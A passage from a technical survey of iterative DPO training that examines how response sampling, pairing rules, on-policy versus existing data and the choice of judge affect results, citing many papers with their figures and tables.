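The win rates don't show whether pairing the best response with the worst works better than pairing it with a random one, and the order of the two methods reversed on a second set of prompts. MT-Bench scores were higher for best against worst both times, by 0.27 and 0.20. Khaki and colleagues proposed the minimum-gap rule themselves. It kept its advantage on MT-Bench when they cut its data to an average of one pair per prompt, so extra data doesn't fully explain the gain.

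A threshold is meaningful only for a given reward model. On the second set of prompts, a threshold of 0.85 produced 33,755 pairs with one reward model and 11,458 with another. With the first model, lowering the threshold to 0.80 doubled the data but cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

### How many answers, and how random

Chat pipelines usually sample between 4 and 16 answers per prompt. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), on a commercial model from 01.AI, gives 16. The description of RLHF Workflow could mean 8 or 16, but *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) lists 8 as the default in RLHFlow, the associated code library. In *BEACON* (2025), the number varies from 3 to 16 because an algorithm determines when to stop sampling for each prompt.

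Sampling more answers makes the best one better and the worst one worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of sampled answers from 5 to 200 for four Llama and Mistral models and paired the best answer with the worst. None of the models improved steadily, and the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly declined.

They then tried 21 pairings of seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the lowest and highest scores, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations either side of it. The most reliable pairing took the chosen answer from two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer from two below. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. When the rejected answer came from one standard deviation above the mean,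 the win rate was only 34.63%. Pairing the highest with the lowest gave the lowest training loss, which led Xiao and colleagues to suspect overfitting.

This problem probably doesn't affect most of the pipelines in earlier sections. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.8 for the lowest of 16 and 2.7 for the lowest of 200. A replication that samples 8 answers instead of 16 should therefore be fairly safe, but one that samples hundreds needs a different pairing rule.

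Xiao and colleagues suggest using the best of all the answers as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. With 400 answers per prompt, this reached 49.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 42.0% for their own best-against-worst run. An earlier group had reported 48.2% with only five answers, so the extra sampling improved the result very little.

Temperature matters even less, at least in a single round of chat training. Li and Khashabi sampled four answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, and win rates after training were 26.9, 26.8 and 26.2%. Asking the model directly for more varied answers lowered their quality, and the trained model scored 21.4%, below the 24.4% it had before training. Temperature can matter more with an answer checker, as it did in the later rounds of Tu and colleagues' run.

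### Why the chosen answer matters more

Papers give conflicting advice on how different the two answers in a pair should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximise the difference in quality and others look for minimal differences. The question is hard to settle partly because improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap, so an experiment can easily confuse the effects of the two.

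Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated them. They collected five existing answers to each prompt, most of them from other models, and ranked them with a large reward model. They then trained an 8B Llama model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, varying one side of the pair at a time. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

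| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 prompts, % | UltraFeedback prompts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved the result by at most 2.9. In a further test, improving the chosen answers while keeping the score gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

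Their theory offers an explanation. If chosen and rejected answers come independently from the distributions $p_c$ and $p_r$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer gains probability only if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Replacing one set of bad answers with a very different set changes little if neither resembles the chosen answers, because the ratio is close to zero for both. The rejected answers do matter when their distribution is nearly the same as that of the chosen answers, because the ratio is then close to 1 everywhere and the model learns almost nothing. This fits the poor result Xiao and colleagues got when both answers came from the top of the distribution.

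The size of the effect may not carry over to iterative DPO. The best answers in Pan and colleagues' data often came from other models, so the trained model was partly learning to imitate those models. In an iterative pipeline, the chosen answer can be no better than the best one the current model writes, and it will be worse if the judge fails to recognise that one. The answers also vary less in quality, and a judge's mistakes about the best answer should do more harm than its mistakes about the worst.

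### When DPO turns into supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also tested a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model generates a new rejected answer each time. They proved that, for small β, this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

The DPO gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. When the rejected answers are random samples from the current model, the downward pushes nearly cancel out. Probabilities must sum to one, so pushing every answer down in proportion to how often it occurs leaves the model where it was. The cancellation is exact if all pairs have equal weight, and a small β keeps the weights close to equal. What remains is

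$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big[-\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The second is a weak penalty on KL divergence from the reference model.

The experimental results were consistent with this. On Open Assistant 2, the length-controlled win rate was 18.7% for continued fine-tuning and 19.0% for online DPO. On UltraFeedback, the rates were 35.8% and 37.6%, and the two methods' scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

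This result means that a team has more or less built a fine-tuning pipeline if it uses fixed answers from a stronger model as the chosen answers and single random samples from its own model as the rejected ones. Ordinary iterative DPO isn't equivalent to fine-tuning, because the judge selects the rejected answer *because* it is bad. The rejected answer is therefore not a random sample, and the downward pushes don't cancel.

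### Whether a better sampler helps

A team can change the distribution that answers are sampled from, as well as how it chooses among finished answers. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) studied how fast DPO learns under different samplers. They considered an idealised case with a finite list of possible answers, a separate adjustable parameter for each, and exact gradients. They defined the error as the difference between the true reward gap of two answers and the gap implied by the model's log-ratios.

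If the sampler draws both answers uniformly, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. The proposed sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which one answer tends to have gained probability relative to the reference model and the other tends to have lost it. This changes the bound to $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After four updates, the bound is about 0.12 for uniform sampling and 0.0006 for the mixed sampler.

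The sigmoid is flat where the reward gap is large, so pairs with a large gap produce weak corrections, and sampling them more often compensates for this. The proven advantage is smaller when gradients are noisy, because the error shrinks quickly only until it is comparable to the noise.

For real language models, Shi and colleagues approximated this sampler by combining the next-word scores of the current and reference models. After three rounds, the win rate against the starting model on a set of safety prompts was 80.7%, compared with 73.3% for DPO on the reference model's answers. Plain on-policy DPO reached 78.3%, so most of that gain came from using fresh answers. On a second set of prompts, the sampler's lead over plain on-policy DPO was 0.9 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Shi and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training pairs and grade these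 results, and they acknowledge that this evaluation is not enough.

Li and Khashabi later used the same sampler as a baseline. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat plain on-policy DPO by 2.0 to 2.5 points in three of four setups and by 0.5 in the fourth. They had no incentive to favour it, so a small benefit seems real. Many pipelines may already get part of this benefit because, as Shi and colleagues point out, taking the best and worst of several answers has roughly the same effect as using a reward-guided sampler.

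### What happens when the loop feeds itself

That analysis assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, under which the sampler affects how fast the model gets to the best solution but not what the solution is. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop the assumption and follow the model over many rounds. They mainly analyse IPO, a close relative of DPO, and reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. For a single prompt, their model of one round is

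$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,\exp(b\,P\mu_t), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

$\pi_t$ contains the probabilities of the candidate answers in round $t$, and $P$ contains the probability that each answer beats each of the others. $\alpha$ sets how far the reference model follows the current model, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). A share $\lambda$ of the answers is fresh, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The paper writes β for $b$, but a larger $b$ ties the model *less* closely to the reference model, the opposite of β in DPO.

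They prove two ways in which the loop can go wrong. The first requires preferences that form a cycle, like rock, paper, scissors. If each of three answers beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the model never settles when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$, any amount of fresh sampling causes this. The second failure occurs when the answers have a clear and consistent ranking, as they do under Bradley–Terry. With $\alpha = 1$, all the probability eventually moves to the top answer. A smaller $\alpha$ makes this collapse incomplete, but less so as $b\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows. Keeping the model closer to a fixed reference model, or using a larger share of outside answers, can guarantee that the process settles.

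A pairwise judge such as PairRM can fail by producing a cycle of preferences, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot. Many of the pipelines in earlier sections replace the reference model every round, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. RLHF Workflow kept the original reference model, so $\alpha = 0$.

These results concern the long run, but published pipelines stop after two to six rounds. The supporting experiments were also simulations and trained no language model. The group ran 3,000 rounds on preference tables built from human ratings, with four answers per table. Because they compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or coherence, the procedure created some of the cycles.

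### Whose answers to train on

Theoretical results mostly favour sampling new answers from the current model in each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that each round of on-policy DPO can make the next round's samples more informative. To reach an error of ε, on-policy training needs a number of samples proportional to ln(1/ε), while training only on the initial model's answers can need a number proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes large enough batches, Bradley–Terry preferences and a judge that follows those preferences exactly.

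Experimental results are less consistent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round they used either the model's own answers or the dataset's existing ones, and PairRM judged both kinds. The table shows length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Answers used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned only | Phi-2 |
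|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Existing, one round | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own, one round | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Existing, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |

Llama did better when trained on its own answers from the start, while Zephyr needed training on other models' answers before it gained 12.5 points from its own. Sun and colleagues propose that a model needs varied data early in preference training and high-quality data later. A simpler explanation, in line with Pan and colleagues, is that even a weak model's best answer is a poor one to use as the chosen answer in a pair. Under either explanation, Yi-Lightning's order of one offline DPO stage followed by two online rounds makes sense for a model without earlier preference training.

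Which responses work better also depends on the type of task. In Li and Khashabi's AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the model's own answers scored 5.7 points higher than training on existing ones in mathematics and 7.0 higher in coding, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations. Over the whole benchmark the two were almost equal, at 27.3% and 27.9%, and an even mixture reached 29.4%. On a model with only supervised fine-tuning, the mixture led by more, with 20.6% against 15.2% and 14.2%.

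The breakdown warrants some caution because each category contains only part of the benchmark's 805 prompts. The on-policy run also gained only 2.9 points over the starting model, compared with 6.7 to 10.8 points in the first-round runs with outside reward models. Li and Khashabi acknowledge that their settings may not have been ideal, and a weak on-policy run would make mixing look better. But Pan and colleagues saw a similar benefit, with a rise from 34.5% to 39.4% when a tenth of the data was on-policy.

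### Choosing data cheaply

Generating and scoring several answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, and many of the resulting pairs do little to improve the model. Earlier selection methods generate all the pairs first and keep those with a large score gap, which saves training time but not sampling time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that the gap is the wrong measure, because a pair with an obvious winner is useless once the model has learned that preference.

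Their system, DOTA, uses the size of a pair's gradient to estimate how strongly the pair would change the current model. Computing this directly would require running both the current and the reference model. They show that the reference model's contribution is negligible as long as the two models stay close, so one pass through the current model is enough. DOTA also selects promising prompts before generating most of the answers. Across 13 tasks and three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut computation to about a third without hurting the results.

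Oh and colleagues found it hard to beat random selection. In Li and Khashabi's tests on existing answers, keeping the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than keeping those with the largest reward gap, which again suggests that the quality of the answers matters.

### What a repetition has to copy

Replacing the model's own answers with existing ones, or the reverse, can raise or lower scores by several points, depending on the starting model. The source of the chosen answers matters most, and taking them from a stronger model is a different method from sampling them all from the model being trained.

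The number of answers and the pairing rule need to be copied together, because pairing the best answer with the worst means something different with 5 answers than with 200. A minimum reward gap can only be copied along with its reward model. If the judge gives whole-number scores, the method also includes how ties are handled. The prompts are worth copying because this is easy when they are public, and because nobody has yet isolated the effect of reusing them.

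Using a sampling temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0 is unlikely to explain a failure to reproduce a chat pipeline's results. The exact choice of rejected answer is also unlikely to explain it, provided that answer is clearly worse than the chosen one. Refined samplers seem to add about two points, which is less than the difference between two groups' runs of the same PairRM recipe.

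## How the choice of judge changes the result

The judge determines which answer the model learns to prefer in each pair selected by the pairing rule. In RLHF Workflow, for example, a different reward model lowered the length-controlled win rate by more than ten points. People who repeat a pipeline often change the judge because of cost or availability, so they need to know how a judge's errors affect the trained model.

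### Four ways of judging

| Judge | How it produces a preference | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring prompt | A language model reads one answer and writes a score, such as 4 out of 5 | Frequent ties; strong dependence on the wording of the prompt |
| Pairwise comparison | A model reads two answers and picks one | The order of the answers can decide the outcome; preferences can contradict one another |
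| Trained reward model | A language model with an added scoring layer returns a decimal number | Biases from its training data; weaker results on unfamiliar prompts |
| DPO's implicit reward | A formula compares the answer's probability under the trained model and the reference model | Dependence on the exact words of the answer |

Some judges combine these. PairRM, for example, is a trained reward model that compares pairs.

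### The wording and scale of a scoring prompt

Yuan and colleagues tested two scoring prompts on the same model, Llama 2 70B fine-tuned only on instruction examples. Both prompts asked for a score out of 5. The additive prompt, used in their main experiment, had the model add points one at a time. The multiple-choice prompt, from an earlier paper, described five levels of quality and asked the model to choose the one that fitted. With the additive prompt, the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did 65.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% with the multiple-choice prompt.

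The 26.6% is well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Ties may explain part of the gap, because a judge that gives both answers a 4 has not ranked them. But the rank correlation with human judgements was also negative, at −0.18, compared with 0.25 for the additive prompt. Yuan and colleagues think the multiple-choice task was hard for the model to break into smaller questions about separate aspects of the answer. If we know only that a language model scored the answers out of 5, we cannot repeat the pipeline.

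Whole-number scores lose information even when the prompt is good. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its own direct comparisons. With a five-point scale, the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

TrustJudge, the proposed remedy, has the judge score each answer out of 100 and averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose, on a five-point scale for simplicity, that a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, so they would tie on that measure, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Averaging several sampled scores, as the self-rewarding pipelines did, is a rougher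 way to get the same benefit. TrustJudge reduced the conflicts to 14.9, 22.6 and 29.2% for the three judges.

When comparing answers directly, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct contradicted itself in 15.2% of sets of five answers, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so in 54.7%. Most contradictions involved ties, such as rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C, rather than the cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) that can keep an iterative loop from settling. The usual procedure shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities from both orders and takes the most likely outcome, which cut the contradictions to 4.4% for the 70B model and 17.8% for the 3B model.

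More consistent scores produced somewhat better training data. Wang, Song and colleagues ran one round of DPO on answers that a range of models gave to 5,000 questions. Replacing the five-point judge with TrustJudge raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The raw win rates rose by 3.2 and 3.7 points. They also report gains of 16.21 and 10.69 points, but those are relative to the models before DPO, and most of that improvement also occurred with the five-point judge.

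### What random errors do

Suppose that a judge labels each pair correctly with probability $p$ and that its mistakes are random. At the first DPO update, all log-ratios are still zero, so every pair has the same weight. A correct label then moves the model in a direction proportional to

$$g = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{better}}\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worse}}\mid x)$$

A wrong label swaps the two answers and turns $g$ into $-g$. The expected update is

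$$p\,g + (1-p)(-g) = (2p-1)\,g$$

A judge with 80% accuracy gives 0.6 of the update that perfect labels would give, and a judge with 65% accuracy gives 0.3. At 50% accuracy, the updates from correct and incorrect labels cancel out. If the judge's errors in Yuan and colleagues' pipeline were random, training on judging examples almost doubled the expected first update, from 0.30 to 0.57 of the perfect-label update.

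The main problem is that the useful signal has shrunk relative to the noise. The smaller update matters less, because a higher learning rate could make up for it, and AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales its steps anyway. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an error bound for a version of DPO that corrects for random label flips. The bound is proportional to $\frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of pairs, so keeping it constant requires $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many pairs. The proof assumes a much simpler model than a full language model, so this factor is only a rough guide.

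*ROPO* (2024) derives how flipped labels affect ordinary DPO. If people prefer one answer with probability $P$ and a share $\eta = 1-p$ of the labels is flipped, the model that minimises the DPO loss prefers that answer with probability $P + (1-2P)\,\eta$.

| Judge's accuracy, % | Expected first update | Pairs needed for the same error bound | Learned preference when the true one is 90%, % |
|---|---|---|---|
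| 100 | 1.0 | 1× | 90 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 1.6× | 82 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 2.8× | 74 |
| 65 | 0.3 | 11× | 62 |

Random errors weaken a preference but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. The loss can also correct for them. Chowdhury and colleagues' version is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c,y_r) - (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r,y_c)}{2p-1}$$

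Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on perfect labels. The team has to know $p$ or tune it as another setting.

### Why a consistent bias does more harm

Real judges also make mistakes that follow a pattern. For example, two judges might each be right on 80% of pairs. The first makes random mistakes, while the second always picks the longer answer, which is the better one in 80% of the pairs. The table shows the expected first update, where 1 is the update from a correct label.

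| Judge | Pairs where the longer answer is better | Pairs where the shorter answer is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Always picks the longer answer | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Two judges can have the same accuracy and the same average update even if one makes random mistakes and the other always prefers the longer answer. A benchmark of judging accuracy can't distinguish them. But the second judge mislabels every pair where the shorter answer is better, and the model can easily generalise from these errors to writing longer answers, whereas random mistakes contain no pattern to learn.

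The usual remedies for noise don't correct a judge's consistent bias either. Adding more pairs only teaches the model the bias more reliably, and averaging several scores from the same judge leaves it in place. In an iterative pipeline, each round pushes the model further in the same direction, as happened with PairRM and answer length in Snorkel's pipeline. A single correction for the whole dataset, like the one above, also fails where the label is wrong more often than right. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates the chance of a wrong label separately for each pair. The loss ignores a pair when that chance is 50%, and can reverse the direction of training when it is higher. This could in theory correct a consistent bias, but only if the estimates are accurate enough to identify where the judge is wrong.

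Judges' strong bias towards the first answer they see does relatively little damage in iterative DPO. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families compare pairs of answers in both orders. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner when the order changed. Simple noise can't explain the second figure, because if a judge picks a given answer with probability $q$ each time, independently of the order, the two verdicts differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is never more than 50%. But in iterative DPO both answers are samples from the same model, and if their order is random, a preference for the first position acts as random error, which wastes data but doesn't teach the model anything false.

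### One training setup, six judges

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, published in April 2026, shows what different judges do to otherwise similar training runs. Oh and colleagues used six:

- a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, as a deliberately weak judge;
- Beaver-7B, a reward model from safety research;
- Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong open reward model;
- GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which compared answers when prompted.

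The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks, with 10,000 examples for each. Harmlessness and helpfulness used Anthropic's public data, and general instruction-following used UltraFeedback. After supervised fine-tuning, each run made 625 DPO updates with newly generated answers and a fixed reference model. This is continuous online DPO, so the results may not carry over exactly to DPO run in separate rounds.

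The group also compared random selection of training pairs with active selection, which picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

The table gives the harmlessness results as averages and standard deviations over three seeds. The judge used in training also determined the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. The benchmark columns show the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard tests that need no judge.

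| Judge | Model | Random: win rate, % | Random: benchmarks | Active: win rate, % | Active: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 ± 38.7 | −11.54 ± 16.03 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 ± 1.3 | −5.33 ± 1.50 | 96.7 ± 1.4 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
| | Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3 ± 12.4 | −1.25 ± 1.61 | 87.5 ± 6.7 | −0.37 ± 0.69 |
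| | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2 ± 4.9 | +0.02 ± 0.85 | 60.5 ± 6.0 | −0.58 ± 0.21 |
| | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 ± 2.8 | +0.20 ± 0.12 | 72.7 ± 2.2 | −0.78 ± 0.44 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | +1.18 ± 0.14 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +0.29 ± 0.84 |
| | Gemma-2B | 73.6 ± 2.9 | +0.30 ± 0.56 | 72.7 ± 1.0 | +0.23 ± 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 ± 2.9 | +0.06 ± 0.24 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | +1.18 ± 0.15 |
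| | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.5 ± 2.2 | +0.33 ± 0.10 | 65.1 ± 3.1 | +0.79 ± 0.05 |

DeBERTa, the weakest judge, awarded the highest win rates, and random selection with it led to the largest benchmark losses. Oh and colleagues write that runs with DeBERTa often combined win rates above 90% with losses of more than 10 points. That may be true of individual runs, but no average combines the two. Among the averages, the clearest example of a high win rate alongside a benchmark loss is Qwen3-1.7B, with a win rate of 97.9% and a loss of 5.33 points. Where the average loss exceeded 10 points, win rates varied widely between seeds.

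A win rate can be badly misleading. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 updates and 4 after 300. By update 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%, possibly because an empty answer contains nothing harmful. In another run, with DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election.

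A strong judge didn't reliably prevent such failures. With random selection on UltraFeedback and Skywork as the judge, all three small models lost an average of 9.4 to 10.4 points, with standard deviations of 16 to 18 points. The same models gained about a point with DeBERTa. The judge's general quality therefore matters less than its behaviour on the particular task, which is hard to measure with three seeds.

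No run with a GPT-5 judge had a comparable average loss, but those runs also used a learning rate one fifth as high, which could explain the stability. With random selection on UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B reached win rates of 54.7% with GPT-5 as the judge, 58.1% with GPT-5 mini and 53.4% with GPT-5 nano. Each judge graded the model it had helped train, so these figures don't show which judge produced the best model.

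Active selection was rarely worth the extra resources. It prevented Gemma-2B's collapses on harmlessness, but on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa it led to an average loss of 9.42 points for Llama-3.2-3B, while random selection led to a gain. Random selection also had the higher win rate with all three GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback.

### Implicit and explicit rewards

DPO's implicit reward is a convenient judge because any DPO-trained model provides it without further training. DICE, for example, used it with a length penalty. The alternative is an explicit reward model, trained separately on the same preference pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares the two on several datasets, with base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They were equally accurate on new examples from the training dataset. On examples from other datasets, the explicit model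 was better in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Iterative DPO creates this kind of shift by design, because the answers come from a model that keeps changing. The same study tested the consequences by running two rounds on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B:

| Judge | Before DPO | After one-off DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
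| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Over the two rounds, the explicit reward model raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 percentage points over one-off DPO, while the implicit reward raised it by 1.0. Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage for a separate reward model, of six points, in a different setup.

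Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the answer, which can be similar for two texts with similar meanings. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-ratios of the exact tokens, so training that raises the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

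In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward was less robust than the explicit model to paraphrased or translated answers. It did about as well or better when the test data came from mathematics or code. This qualifies the earlier finding, since the implicit reward isn't worse under every kind of change. But when a retrained model answers similar questions in new words, the change is closer to paraphrasing, where the implicit reward was weaker.

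They also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that the implicit reward is worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The language model behind the implicit reward could not produce a single correct route, yet the implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward.

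### Whether a better reward model gives a better model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether picking the reward model with the highest score on a benchmark such as RewardBench is a good way to choose a judge. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, using PPO with four different reward models. Two of the reward models were trained on UltraFeedback alone and two on a larger mixture of datasets. The third column shows how much the average score rose when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers from the Tülu model before PPO training.

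| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO, % | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO, % | Average of all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the model with the lowest average. RewardBench scores differed by almost 19 points, while the final averages differed by only 1.2. The best-of-16 test was a slightly better predictor, since it identified the reward model that led to the highest average. It also resembles the judge's task in iterative DPO, which is to pick the chosen answer from a set of samples, so it is probably the more useful check before training.

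Ivison and colleagues found that weaker reward models had trouble with prompts unlike those in their training data. On prompts from the GSM8K training set, a 70B reward model raised arithmetic accuracy from 46% to 62%, but the 13B UltraFeedback model did worse on these than on UltraFeedback prompts. Anyone who moves a pipeline to new prompts should therefore check the old judge on them first. These results come from PPO, which uses the size of each reward, whereas DPO uses only the order of two answers. A judge may matter more in an iterative DPO pipeline, as the ten-point drop in RLHF Workflow suggests.

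The choice of labels also affects DPO. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and scores for aspects such as helpfulness and honesty. One-off DPO achieved an overall result of 61.0 with labels based on the average of the aspect scores, and 60.3 with labels based on the overall score. Ivison and colleagues concluded that accurate preferences matter more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers, whereas Pan and colleagues emphasised the quality of the chosen answer. The two findings are compatible, since a more accurate judge chooses a better answer from the same set.

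### Judges that favour related models

Language models that act as judges may favour their own answers or those of related models. This is difficult to measure because a judge from a strong family could favour its relatives because their answers are better. Awuni and colleagues found that the obvious statistic, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for others, mostly reflected quality, and made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. They therefore kept the answers fixed and compared judges. Each of the four families received more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma.

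Other studies found less uniform results. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' bias towards their own answers on Arena-Hard ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce it.

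A judge's bias towards its own model family can distort labels directly only when a pair mixes answers from different models, as in many existing datasets. In ordinary iterative DPO, both answers come from the same model, but the bias can still enter through style. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and that this familiarity statistically accounted for 61% of the same-family effect. If a judge tends to choose the answer that sounds more like its own writing, each round will move the trained model towards that style.

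An evaluator related to the judge may favour the model trained using that judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) trained pairs of student models on data from different large models, their teachers, then had both teachers grade the students. Its leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the excess is 10 points on an average of 50, or 20%. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the teachers.

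| Training and relation between teacher and evaluator | Leakage score, % |
|---|---|
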